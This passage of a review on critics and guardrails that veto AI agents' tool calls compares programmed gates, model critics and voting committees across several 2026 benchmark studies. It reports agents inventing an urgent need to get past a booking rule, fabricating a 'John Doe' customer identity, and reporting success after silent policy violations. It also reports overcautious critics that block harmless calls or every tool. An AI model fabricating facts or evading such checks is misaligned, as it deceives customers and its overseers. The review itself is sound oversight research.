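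The researchers were testing their own critic against a rival, ToolSafe, which did far worse here than in its original evaluation. Differences in the agents or the set-up may explain part of the gap. The benefit was also smaller for GPT-5.1, which completed 70% of tasks with no critic and 73% with the new one, while attack success fell from 27% to 11%.

*LEANGUARD* offers a cleaner test of whether giving the agent reasons for a block matters, because the same programmed check applied the same rules in both versions. In one version, the agent learned only that the call had not run. In the other, it also learned which rule it had broken and received a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm the exchange. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 τ²-bench tasks per version.

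When refusals included reasons, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Recoveries, in which an agent met the missing requirement and then made the call, rose from 34 to 48. Task success was 72.7% with no check, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with reasons. The drop from no check to bare refusals was small but statistically significant, while success with reasons did not differ significantly from either. Even with reasons, agents recovered only 9% of denied actions, but many of the rest, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, should never go through.

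Letting the agent revise its plan after a block made little difference in a test of four commercial models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) gave each model 400 scenarios involving tool calls. Blocking alone reduced unsafe executions from 10.6% to 7.7%. Allowing revision reduced them to 7.1%, a further drop that could easily be due to chance, and task completion stayed at about 71% throughout. The researchers work for the company that makes the guardrail, so they had no obvious reason to understate the benefit.

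Feedback helped more when the same guardrail reviewed written answers. Of 426 rejected answers, 49.1% passed after up to three retries without feedback, and 60.3% passed when the model received the critic's comments. When a separate safety model rewrote the answers, 96.9% passed, but their average usefulness fell from 4.70 to 3.65 out of 5. The same critic decided which answers passed, so a high pass rate did not guarantee better answers.

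Feedback can also include a specific call that the agent is allowed to make. The guard in *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns a written procedure into formal rules and uses them to suggest a permitted next step. On airline workflows adapted from τ²-bench, it raised pass^5 from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither model was tested with a guard that blocks without suggesting a next step, so these gains reflect the whole system. Gemma 4 was tested with such guards on the retail workflows, where its pass^5 was 16% with no guard, 19% to 21% with three guards that made no suggestions of this kind, and 40% with *MENTOR*.

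### Stopping violations without completing the task safely

A weak agent may complete almost no tasks safely even if a critic blocks most of its violations. Sah and colleagues compared three designs on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. In the first, the agent called tools without review. The second added a planner and a general critic, which looked for errors but did not have the written policy. The third also gave the critic the policy's safety rules. Each of the 2,970 runs used one small model, either GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B, for every role.

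| Model and domain | Task success: no critic / general / policy | Safe success: no critic / general / policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 25.3% / 23.3% | 0.0% / 0.7% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 20.0% / 21.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 26.0% / 25.3% | 0.7% / 5.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 5.5% / 5.5% | 2.6% / 4.4% / 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the critic intercepted up to 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden proposals on retail tasks, yet fewer than 1% of those tasks ended in safe success. Most violations involved identifiers the agent had made up. In one run without a critic, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The lookup worked, and the agent completed the task.

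The critic reportedly stopped 94% of forbidden proposals, which is hard to reconcile with nearly every success still being unsafe. The rule that lets a proposal through after three rejections explains little of this discrepancy, because only 28 of the 1,980 reviewed runs reached that point. The script that audited the finished runs may have applied a stricter standard than the critic, since it found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs.

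Rejections also did less damage to overall task success than the low recovery rates suggest. Depending on the model and domain, agents completed only about 6% to 26% of tasks after a rejection by the critic, but they rarely succeeded without one either. Across all reviewed runs, success varied with the kind of trouble the agent met:

| Events during the run | Task success |
|---|---|
| No rejection or environment error | 21.3% |
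| Rejection by the critic only | 18.7% |
| Environment error only, such as an invalid tool call | 13.1% |
| Both | 7.7% |

In 378 runs, about a fifth of the total, the agent faced both environment errors and rejections. If the losses from each had simply added up, about 10.5% of these runs would have succeeded. Sah and colleagues suggest that environment errors use up turns and disrupt the agent's reasoning, leaving it less able to handle a rejection. Difficult tasks probably also cause more of both problems, so the comparison cannot show how much harm the combination itself did.

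The designs with a planner and critic used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the agent alone, although some of the extra tokens came from the planner.

### How attempts to recover fail

Some agents repeat an action that the critic has already refused. In the 28 runs where Sah and colleagues' critic rejected three proposals in a row, it gave the same reason each time, and only one of those runs succeeded. When the researchers recalculated the results as if a third rejection had ended the run, task success fell by at most 0.3 percentage points, so a higher retry limit would probably not have helped. Such loops were rare, as more than 95% of rejections were followed by a proposal that the critic accepted.

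Loops can last much longer when the critic is wrong. In one *MENTOR* test, a model critic called DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row by Gemma 4 on the grounds that every action needed the customer's confirmation. The procedure required confirmation only for certain actions, and most of the blocked calls were harmless lookups. Gemma 4 cycled through the same three calls until it reached its limit. DynaGuard's input included only calls that had run, so it had no record of its earlier refusals and kept giving the same explanation.

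Giving reasons for a block reduces this repetition. In the *LEANGUARD* test, the 2-billion-parameter model attempted each denied action 1.9 times on average after bare refusals and 1.4 times when given reasons. Agents also repeat calls when tools fail. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a test of faulty tools in which agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials.

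More turns help an agent that is making slow progress. With the policy critic, GLM-4-9B had completed 14% of airline tasks after 10 turns and 25% after 30. But extra turns do little for an agent that cannot work out what to do next. In a separate test on retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B's success rose from 3.2% to 5.2% when Sah and colleagues raised the limit from 15 to 30 turns, then stayed flat up to 80. Safe success remained near zero at every limit.

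An agent may also try another forbidden route after a refusal. In a *MENTOR* task, a user asked for business class on a short flight. The rules allowed this only for an urgent business need, so the booking tool rejected the request and named the missing condition. Agents without a guard often responded by inventing an urgent need. DynaGuard blocked the invented need in ten runs but accepted it in two. Giving a reason for a refusal can therefore show an agent what to fabricate, unless the check relies on evidence the agent cannot write. *MENTOR* avoided most of these attempts by suggesting an economy booking.

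Agents can also ignore the refusal and answer anyway. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) studied a search tool that refused to return results for questions its documents could not answer. With these refusals, the share of such questions that Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer rose from 24.4% to 83.7%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, it rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. A search tool's refusal differs from a critic's veto, but the result is a reason not to assume that newer models respond better to refusals.

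False blocks may be especially hard to recover from. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) followed agents after a guard, AttriGuard, blocked their calls in tasks containing outside text that conflicted with the user's request. The agent went on to do what the user had authorized after 12 of 13 correct blocks, but after none of the nine false blocks. The sample covers only 14 tasks, but the difference is plausible because a false block removes the permitted action, which the agent can still take after a correct block. In the earlier comparison, a second attempt would then reduce the side effects of correct blocks but leave the harm from false ones almost unchanged.

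In the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested, a block could also switch off the next security check. This happened in 22 runs and let 18 sensitive calls run unchecked. Fifteen of them did what the user had authorized, but two carried out the unauthorized action. The fault was specific to that version, but it shows why tests of a gate should include the calls that follow a block.

### Corrections that disappear

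In a multi-stage pipeline, the agent that must act on a correction may not be the one that made the mistake. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied a chain of four agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer) that turned company filings into financial reports. They altered 346 numbers in the researcher's output. With no checks, 60.7% of these errors survived in the final reports. Programmed gates after each stage, which compared the numbers with reference values, reduced this to 16.2%.

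These gates marked wrong values, attached corrections and passed the text to the next agent rather than refusing the work. In 87 of 266 interventions, the wrong number disappeared but the next agent omitted the correct one, leaving a gap in the analysis. Only one of the 266 interventions mistakenly targeted a correct value. A gate that checked for the presence of the corrected number as well as the absence of the wrong one could catch these omissions.

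The gaps probably explain why a model gave the gated reports a lower rating (3.93 out of 5) than reports that had only a final check (4.44). The model judged internal consistency without seeing the filings, so it could penalize a missing figure but not reward the removal of a false one. The gated reports did much better on factual accuracy, with 68.6% containing none of the planted errors, compared with 20.0% of those that had only a final check.

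Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method, but their comparison of the gates with a final check does not isolate timing. The final check, which left 58.4% of errors in place, could detect an error but could not correct the report or send it back, so the gates had more authority as well as an earlier position. Early checks do have an advantage, because a wrong cost figure is easier to spot before an analyst has used it to calculate a growth rate and a writer has explained that rate. The first gate detected 75.4% of the errors and the last gate only 10.7%, although the earlier gates had already removed many of them.

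## Should a program or a language model hold the veto?

Either a program or a language model can hold the veto, because the power to block comes from the software that runs the tool calls. Afoud and Wu make this argument for their own design, in which a controller written as ordinary code enforces every verdict. With such a controller, a model critic's authority doesn't depend on the model being reliable. Consistency alone doesn't make a programmed check trustworthy, because the check passes any error that its condition doesn't describe.

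Their pilot is too small to show which kind of critic is better. Programmed checks produced eight of the nine corrections, but they also made 24 rejections, compared with three by the model critics that reviewed answers. In both cases, one rejection in three led to a correction. Another model critic rejected all five plans it reviewed, typically because the plan could not guarantee what a search would return, which no plan can do. The versions with programmed checks also blocked repeated identical actions, which may explain part of their advantage.

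### From a policy sentence to a refusal

The airline's cancellation rule shows how a written policy becomes a programmed check. The policy allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours (*B*), the airline cancelled the flight (*A*), the ticket is in business class (*C*), or the customer has insurance (*I*) that covers the reason for cancelling (*R*).

A gate needs the opposite condition, under which it should refuse:

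refuse = not B, and not A, and not C, and not (I and R)

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that derived this rule from the policy document and attached it to the cancellation tool as a gate. Suppose again that the agent proposes to cancel an uninsured economy ticket, bought three days ago, for a flight that is still scheduled. The gate checks these facts in the records. No ground for cancellation holds, so the software doesn't run the call. The agent receives an error with the rule's name and the policy sentence, and can explain the rule to the customer.

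If the customer had insurance, the records might not settle the question, because the reason for cancelling appears only in the conversation. The designer would have to block the call, allow it or pass the question to a critic that can interpret the customer's words. The designer faces a similar choice when facts are missing. In *NOMOS*, a rule written as a prohibition lets a call through if the relevant fact is missing, while a rule written as a precondition blocks it. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer preconditions for consent and authorization.

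### Checks written by hand

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote gates to stop what they call silent policy violations. The airline tools in τ²-bench don't enforce the policy, so a wrongful cancellation produces no error and the agent may report success. When the agent was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool error, so an operator would have had no signal to retry.

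The four gates covered cancellations and changes to baggage, the number of passengers, and records the agent had not yet read. Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, they raised success from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Pass^5 rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. GPT-5.2's success rate also rose, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the 95% interval for that gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and nobody has repeated the test.

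In one task, the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates solved it in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without them solved it in at most 1 of 16. The gate took the booking time from the database, so the customer's false claim could not affect the result. But in another task, the agent failed all five attempts because the gate repeatedly blocked it and it never found a permitted plan.

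Reddy and colleagues compared the blocked calls with the benchmark's reference solutions and found that all 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. They attribute nearly all of the gain to the cancellation gate, but the evidence is weak, since removing that gate from a set of five lowered success by only 2 points. Removing any one of the other four raised success by 3 to 6 points. This was true even of the passenger gate, whose nine blocks were all correct.

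A gate also adds little if the tool already enforces the policy. Many of the retail tools reject forbidden calls. On eight retail tasks, the success rate was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a coding mistake that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

### Checks compiled by a model

Yu and colleagues at the company Corners use a 26-billion-parameter model for most of the work of writing and maintaining gates like these. The model reads the policy clause by clause, matches each clause to a condition from a fixed, human-prepared list, and names the tools the rule applies to. It does this five times. Ordinary code repairs or rejects proposals that could not work, a majority vote removes unstable ones, and the finished gate runs without a language model.

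The repairs matter because the model can propose unworkable or needless rules. Given the retail instruction to authenticate each customer first, it proposed blocking every tool until that was done, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past authentication. For the airline policy, it proposed requiring the customer's confirmation before eight tools that only look up or calculate something. Of 79 airline proposals, 29 had structural faults like these, and ten distinct rules remained at the end. In a separate test without checks or voting, 8 of 14 airline rules could not work. A frontier model made similar mistakes, including a rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools.

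These structural checks cannot show that a rule means the same as the policy, so Yu and colleagues replay the rules over recorded conversations and count how often each would have blocked a call in a successful run. In telecom, an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment had become a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. The replay easily exposed this error because the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. A subtler error survived, in which "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that also blocked cabin upgrades, which the policy permits.

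Mistranslation is a general risk. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of models' translations into a formal planning language preserved the original meaning. Choosing from a short list of conditions is probably easier than writing in such a language, but it limits what the rules can express.

When the same 26-billion-parameter model acted as the agent, the compiled airline gate reduced the share of database changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. The starting figure drops to 36.8% under a looser reading of the policy, in which one "yes" from the customer can cover several announced changes. In retail, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, with no significant change in task success. A separate, hand-written set of rules identified the violations, so these rates cover only the clauses in that set.

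### A programmed gate against a model critic

Yu and colleagues also built a model critic that read the conversation before every database change. The table gives its results on the 50 airline tasks.

| Critic | pass^1 | pass^5 | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 20.0% | 20.1 s |
| Programmed gate | 47.6% | 32.0% | 21.3 s |
| Model critic | 47.2% | 38.0% | 37.1 s |

Task success did not differ significantly between the gate and the model critic, but the test was too small to show that they are equally good. The 95% interval for the difference in pass^5 runs from 6 points in the gate's favor to 18 in the model critic's. The model critic made runs 74% longer and needed 347 model calls over 250 runs. When it ran on a weaker local model, its pass^5 fell to 16%, significantly below the gate's. This matters to organizations that need a local model because they cannot send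 customer conversations to an outside provider.

In a test by its own designers, the model critic in *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) did better than ToolGuard, which generates code guards from a policy. The critic ran on the same model as the agent. The figures are pass^4 on the airline tasks.

| Agent | No critic | Code guards | Model critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
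| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The code guards blocked 71% to 79% of proposed changes, while the model critic blocked 37% to 58%. On the 26 tasks that required a change, the code guards lowered Sonnet's pass^4 from 50% to 19%, and the model critic raised it from 50% to 58%.

ToolGuard's main handicap was that it had no access to the conversation. By Kang and colleagues' count, 29 of the airline policy's 43 requirements depend on the dialogue or on earlier tool results. Two booking calls can be identical even though the customer agreed to only one of them, and a critic that sees only the call must misjudge one. If *p*(*H*, *A*) is the probability that a call *A* is permitted given the history *H*, then hiding the history increases the squared error of the best possible prediction by

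E[Var(p(H, A) | A)]

Suppose half of all identical calls come after a clear "yes" and the other half do not. Without the history, the best estimate for every call is 50%, which gives a squared error of 0.25. Using the history could reduce that error to zero.

This limit applies to any critic, including a language model. When the researchers hid the conversation from a model critic, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks that required a change. But code can use part of the history. The *NOMOS* gate tracks tool results and the customer's confirmations, which may be why it performed about as well as a model critic when ToolGuard did not. Each team was also testing its own design against a rival's.

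### What each kind of critic gets wrong

Code has to reduce a conversation to fixed conditions, which can fit the conversation poorly. In the *NOMOS* gate, each confirmation covers one attempted change. One customer confirmed a booking, but the agent's tool call failed because of a formatting error. The gate then blocked the retry because the failed attempt had used up the confirmation, so the agent transferred the customer to a human.

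A rule about intent can block far more legitimate work. Yu and colleagues used AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks to test a gate against prompt injections that let the agent act only on people, channels and links the user had named. Successful attacks fell from 70.5% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Many legitimate requests, such as summarizing an article a colleague has posted, require the agent to follow a link it has just read, which the rule cannot distinguish from an attacker's link.

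Model critics can interpret such context, but their error rates vary widely, and they make mistakes on facts that code can check easily. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 160 database changes that their hand-written rules had already classified. When the model judged the changes against the clauses those rules covered, it disagreed with the rules in 77 cases. In 30 of these, the model was wrong about a fact in the transcript. For instance, it said that four bookings made 23 hours earlier fell outside the 24-hour cancellation window. The rules were wrong in three cases, and nearly all the others were disagreements over how to interpret the policy's confirmation requirement.

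False claims by a customer can also mislead a model critic. On tasks requiring a refusal in Kang and colleagues' test, a false claim that a supervisor had approved the request lowered pass^4 from 100% to 88%. That was still better than the 75% GPT-5.4 achieved without a critic.

### Combining the two

*Think Before You Act* (2026) divides the work by the evidence each rule needs. Code checks dates, amounts and other facts in the records, and reports a violation only when the records prove it. A decision model, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, handles questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked to cancel. It objects only when it estimates a probability of 5% or less that a requirement is met.

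If the code or the model objects, the agent receives the reasons and can revise its call. After two revisions, the next proposal goes through unchecked, so neither critic has a final veto. The table shows a single trial on the airline tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent.

| Check before each database change | Task success |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Every change sent back once, right or wrong | 50% |
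| Decision model only | 57% |
| Code only | 68% |
| Code and decision model | 72% |

Code alone produced most of the gain. Adding the model gained four more points, or about two tasks, which could easily be chance. The value of the verdicts also depends on the agent. With gpt-oss-120b, sending changes back at random raised pass^3 from 32% to 42%, as much as the full system did, so the agent may have benefited more from trying again than from the criticism.

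On 260 labelled changes, the decision model caught 32 of 101 bad ones and flagged only 2 of 159 good ones. The low false-positive rate suits a critic that can hold up work, but the recall is poor, partly because 42 of the bad changes violated nothing the questions checked. The questions covered the policy but not the details of what the customer wanted.

The decision model can also catch an agent that gives up too early, which a veto over database changes cannot do. In the telecom tasks, it checked for untried required repair steps before the agent handed the customer to a human. With this check and the one on database changes, pass^3 rose for all eight agents, including from 39.5% to 80.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the telecom gain disappeared in a test where a different model played the customer.

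Another design lets the model add restrictions but never remove them. In Yang's *AgentTrust* (2026), rules first screen each of an agent's actions, such as a command to delete files. The system consults a model only about doubtful cases and then applies the stricter of the two verdicts. If the model is unavailable, the system sends the action for review instead of running it.

A stricter division would let only the program veto actions and limit the model to advice. Code would refuse to cancel the uninsured economy ticket, while a model would warn the agent if an insured customer's reason did not seem to be covered. The model's false alarms could no longer block correct work directly, but a violation that only the model detected would go through whenever the agent ignored the warning. The ablation in *Think Before You Act* does not test this division, because its decision model could also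 send calls back.

A model critic can also help improve the programmed checks. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, a model critic noticed that an agent had submitted an empty placeholder as its answer, which had passed all seven programmed checks on answers. A new check for this error took only three lines of code. Afoud and Wu recommend using a model critic during development, converting its recurring catches into code, and keeping it in the live system only for questions of meaning. Code written this way still needs testing against real calls. In *Think Before You Act*, a model reviewed examples of the calls its own code had flagged and corrected the bugs it found, which cut the code's false-positive rate from 11.3% to 1.4%.

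## Do several critics work better than one?

A second critic can make a gate stricter or more lenient, depending on how the software combines the verdicts. If either critic can block an action, the pair misses fewer errors than a single critic but stops more correct work. Requiring both to object has the opposite effect. Both effects are strongest when the critics make unrelated mistakes, but language models often make the same ones.

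### Combining vetoes

Suppose two critics make independent errors, and each catches 80% of bad actions and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. If each has a veto, a bad action gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so recall rises to 96%. A correct action must pass both critics, which happens 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so false blocks rise to 9.75%. If the software blocks an action only when both critics object, recall falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and false blocks fall to 0.25%.

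The table applies these rates to 1,000 actions, of which 50 are bad. As before, *L* is the cost of a bad action that takes effect and *C* is the cost of losing a correct one.

| Rule for blocking | Bad actions that take effect | Correct actions lost | Cost if L = 10, C = 1 | Cost if L = 2, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic objects (only one critic) | 10 | 47.5 | 147.5 | 67.5 |
| Either of two objects | 2 | 92.6 | 112.6 | 96.6 |
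| Both of two object | 18 | 2.4 | 182.4 | 38.4 |
| At least two of three object | 5.2 | 6.9 | 58.9 | 17.3 |

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz studied the same choice in organizations that accept or reject projects. In their hierarchy, a lower bureau passes the projects it likes to a higher bureau, and either can reject them. In their polyarchy, two firms judge projects separately, and a project goes ahead if either accepts it. If each judge accepts a given project with probability *a*, the hierarchy accepts it with probability a² and the polyarchy with probability 2a − a². The polyarchy's probability is higher by 2a(1 − a), which is positive unless the judges are certain to agree. A hierarchy therefore rejects more bad projects and more good ones, however one defines good and bad.

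A pipeline in which every critic has a veto is a hierarchy in this sense, while one that blocks only when all critics object is a polyarchy. Sah and Stiglitz show that a better supply of projects favours the polyarchy. With two critics, base rate *p*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, requiring both to object is the cheaper rule when

(1 − p) f (1 − f) C > p r (1 − r) L

In the example, asking a second critic to confirm a block works better than giving it its own veto if a bad action does less than about 5.6 times as much harm as blocking a correct one. If only 1% of the agent's actions are bad, the threshold rises to about 29 times. The case for confirmation therefore gets stronger as working agents improve.

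The two rules also differ in how much reviewing they require. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares a committee, which pays every member to evaluate every project, with a hierarchy, which saves money because its higher levels see only the projects that the lower levels have passed. Critics can also work in sequence, and a second critic that only confirms blocks would need to read just the actions that the first critic flags, 87.5 on average, while one with its own veto would have to read the other 912.5.

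The 1988 paper also covers larger groups. If *n* members each approve a project with probability *a*, and the project needs at least *k* approvals, the chance of acceptance is

h = Σ C(n, j) aʲ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

A simple majority is the best rule when each member is as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, and the expected loss from bad projects equals the expected gain from good ones. The best number of approvals to require grows with the size of the group, but by less than one for each new member. Requiring unanimous approval therefore becomes too strict as critics are added. If five independent critics like those in the example each had a veto, they would block about 23% of correct actions.

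In the table, majority voting with three critics has a recall of 89.6% and a false-positive rate of 0.7%, both better than a single critic's. This result depends heavily on the critics making errors independently.

### When critics share errors

If neither critic can see whether a ticket is insured, both may approve the same forbidden cancellation, so giving the second critic a veto adds nothing. If both misread the rule about customer confirmation, they may both object to the same correct booking, so requiring both to object before blocking an action doesn't protect it.

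The size of this effect depends on the correlation *ρ* (rho) between the critics' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the critics always err together. If each misses a share *m* of bad actions, both miss the same one with probability

m² + ρ m (1 − m)

If two critics each miss 20% of errors (m = 0.2) and their misses are correlated at ρ = 0.5, 12% of errors get past both, compared with 4% if the misses were independent. Giving each critic a veto therefore raises recall from 80% to only 88%. If false alarms are equally correlated, requiring both critics to object lowers false blocks from 5% to only 2.6%, rather than to 0.25%. At a correlation of 1, the second critic adds cost without improving either rate.

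Using critics from different companies may make their errors less correlated, but Andrade and colleagues found the same leniency towards flawed work in several model families. Another option is to give the critics different evidence. A programmed check that reads the booking record and a model that reads the conversation share fewer causes of error than two models that read the same transcript.

Letting critics talk before they vote can make their errors more alike. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues had three agents debate exam and reasoning questions and changed only the rule for reaching a decision. The agents in each debate ran on the same model, and the main results come from Llama 3 8B, which was already small and dated when the study appeared in February 2025. Accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds of debate before voting and to rise slightly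 with more agents. Having every agent draft an answer before seeing the others' work improved results by up to 3.3%.

The agents also agreed too easily for strict rules to have much effect. Under the consensus rules, they settled on an answer after 1.42 rounds on average. Requiring all three to agree, rather than a majority, changed the average score by at most 2.3 points on any of the six tests. Under approval voting, where an agent can back as many answers as it likes, agents often backed all of them, and 59% of debates ended without a decision.

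Overall, consensus did better on knowledge questions and voting did better on reasoning questions, although voting's lead was uneven, at 26 points on murder mysteries and only 0.2 points on StrategyQA, a test of multistep reasoning. The reading-comprehension test is closer to a critic's job because it includes questions that the text doesn't answer, which the agents should decline. Consensus did better on those questions, while voting did better on the answerable ones. This resembles the trade-off between missed errors and false blocks, although the agents were choosing answers, not reviewing someone else's actions.

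### A committee with four kinds of vote

A committee does not have to treat every objection alike. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, describe Paimon, a system whose agents set up, run and analyse computer simulations of atoms. Two GPT-5 critics separately read an agent's full work history, and each casts one of four votes:

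- **Pass:** the agent followed its instructions and the critic found no errors.
- **Concern:** something may be wrong, for example because the agent did not inspect its output files.
- **Reject:** there is a definite error that the agent must correct.
- **Malicious:** the agent knows that it has not succeeded and is fabricating results to get past the checks.

One Malicious vote fails the subtask. One Reject vote sends the work back for revision, as do Concern votes from more than half of the critics. Otherwise the work passes. With two critics, a single Concern vote is exactly half, so it isn't enough to send the work back. Either critic can therefore stop work from passing by reporting a definite error, but a doubt stops it only if both critics report one. This is a sensible compromise if critics' definite objections are more reliable than their doubts.

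When the committee demands a revision, another model summarizes the objections for the agent. The committee gets two turns, and if it still wants changes after the second, the subtask fails. The software normally restarts a failed subtask once with the agent's memory cleared, then reports a second failure to the agent that manages the project. The committee reviews each script from the agent that runs the main simulations before the job starts, which avoids wasting hours of computing time. It reviews the other agents' work when they try to finish.

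Park and colleagues generated 100 simulation scripts for each task, with and without the committee. With the committee, the share of correct scripts rose from 72% to 95% for a thermal conductivity task and from 19% to 34% for a harder task, simulating the deposition of copper on a surface. On the first task, the agent often left out an option that the heat calculation needed, which would have produced a plausible but wrong answer. The committee compared the script with the software's documentation and told the agent what was missing.

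In a longer workflow that measures how fast lithium ions move through a battery liquid, the committee also reduced errors that users would struggle to notice. Among runs that reached the last stage, the share that failed but still reported a value within a factor of two of the correct one dropped from 17.8% to 7.5%.

These tests compare using the committee with using no critic, so they cannot show what the second critic or the voting rule contributed. Because both critics run on the same model and read the same history, their errors are probably correlated. In the script tests, the critics ran on GPT-5 and the agent they reviewed ran on the weaker GPT-5-mini, so a single GPT-5 critic might have produced much of the gain. The software could also restart a subtask up to ten times in those tests, and the researchers scored only scripts that the committee had passed, so part of the improvement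 may come from discarding bad attempts and trying again.

### A deployed system with several vetoes

The data-analysis system at Isotopes AI gives separate vetoes to critics of plans, code, charts and final outputs. After a rejection, the team that produced the work tries again under the same plan, and repeated failures go to the user. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues compare the critics to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice matters only if it lines up with holes in the others.

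They report on 522 sessions with the deployed system:

| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Passed every critic at the first attempt | 130 |
| Accepted after revisions for the code critic | 337 |
| Accepted after revisions for the chart critic | 7 |
| Accepted after revisions for the output critic | 7 |
| Passed by the critics but rejected by the user | 41 |

Users thus accepted the results of 481 sessions, or 92.1%. In the 392 sessions that did not pass cleanly, retries accounted for 38.6% of the credits charged to customers and 21.8% of the processing time. The 109 sessions that needed at least six retries used 68% of the credits spent on retries.

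The figures do not support the conclusion of Vijayaraghavan and colleagues that the critics reduced an error rate from 75% to 7.9%. The 75% is the share of sessions in which a critic demanded changes or the user rejected the result. If a critic rejected correct code and then approved a second version, the session counts as a caught error. The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure such false blocks. The 7.9% omits errors that users did not notice and may include results they rejected as a matter of taste.

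Nor do the figures show that the critics fail independently. The researchers multiply the 75% by the share of sessions that escaped the code and chart critics (12.2%) and the share of those that escaped the output critic (85.4%), and get almost exactly the observed 7.9%. But they calculated these shares from the same sessions, so the product had to match:

392/522 × 48/392 × 41/48 = 41/522

The output critic caught only 7 of the 48 problems that reached it. The researchers think the remaining problems probably involved ambiguous requests and personal preferences that no critic could have known about. Another possibility is that the output critic shares the earlier critics' blind spots.

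The report also describes a test on one accounting task, matching nine invoices to an expense report. The system was right in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 6 of 10 for a single agent. That gap could still be due to chance, and the two systems differed in much more than their critics. No version let the same critics comment but not block. Since a rejection leads to another attempt, a writer agent that followed good advice might have made the same corrections without a veto. The report is useful evidence of what such a pipeline costs and how often its users are satisfied, but not of whether the critics need vetoes.

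### Comments and corrections together

An older experiment combined critics with different powers. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) sabotaged one agent in a team and tried two defences. The Challenger is an addition to every agent's instructions, telling it to judge whether each message it receives contains deliberate errors, so that every agent can criticise the others' work. The Inspector is an extra agent that can override the others, because it intercepts all messages and rewrites any it considers faulty.

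The table shows the share of 164 programming problems solved by a team with an analyst, a coder and a tester, all running on GPT-3.5. The researchers sabotaged the coder by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages.

| Condition | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Rewritten instructions | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
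| Inserted errors | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

Neither power was better in both cases, as the Inspector did better against the rewritten instructions and the Challenger against the inserted errors. Together they recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. But they solved only about one to three more problems than the better defence alone, because a second critic can add little when the first already catches most errors.

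The defences did almost no harm when there was no sabotage. This is encouraging, but the test was unusually easy because the defences' instructions warned of a "vicious agent" in the team and the errors were deliberate. Ordinary mistakes by a current model may be harder to spot, and critics that expect sabotage may raise more false alarms when the work is more ambiguous.

### When nobody checks the whole

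Several critics can approve every part of a project and still miss a fault in the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams of nine, all running on Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, they built a program that reads hospital records and decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Nobody could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

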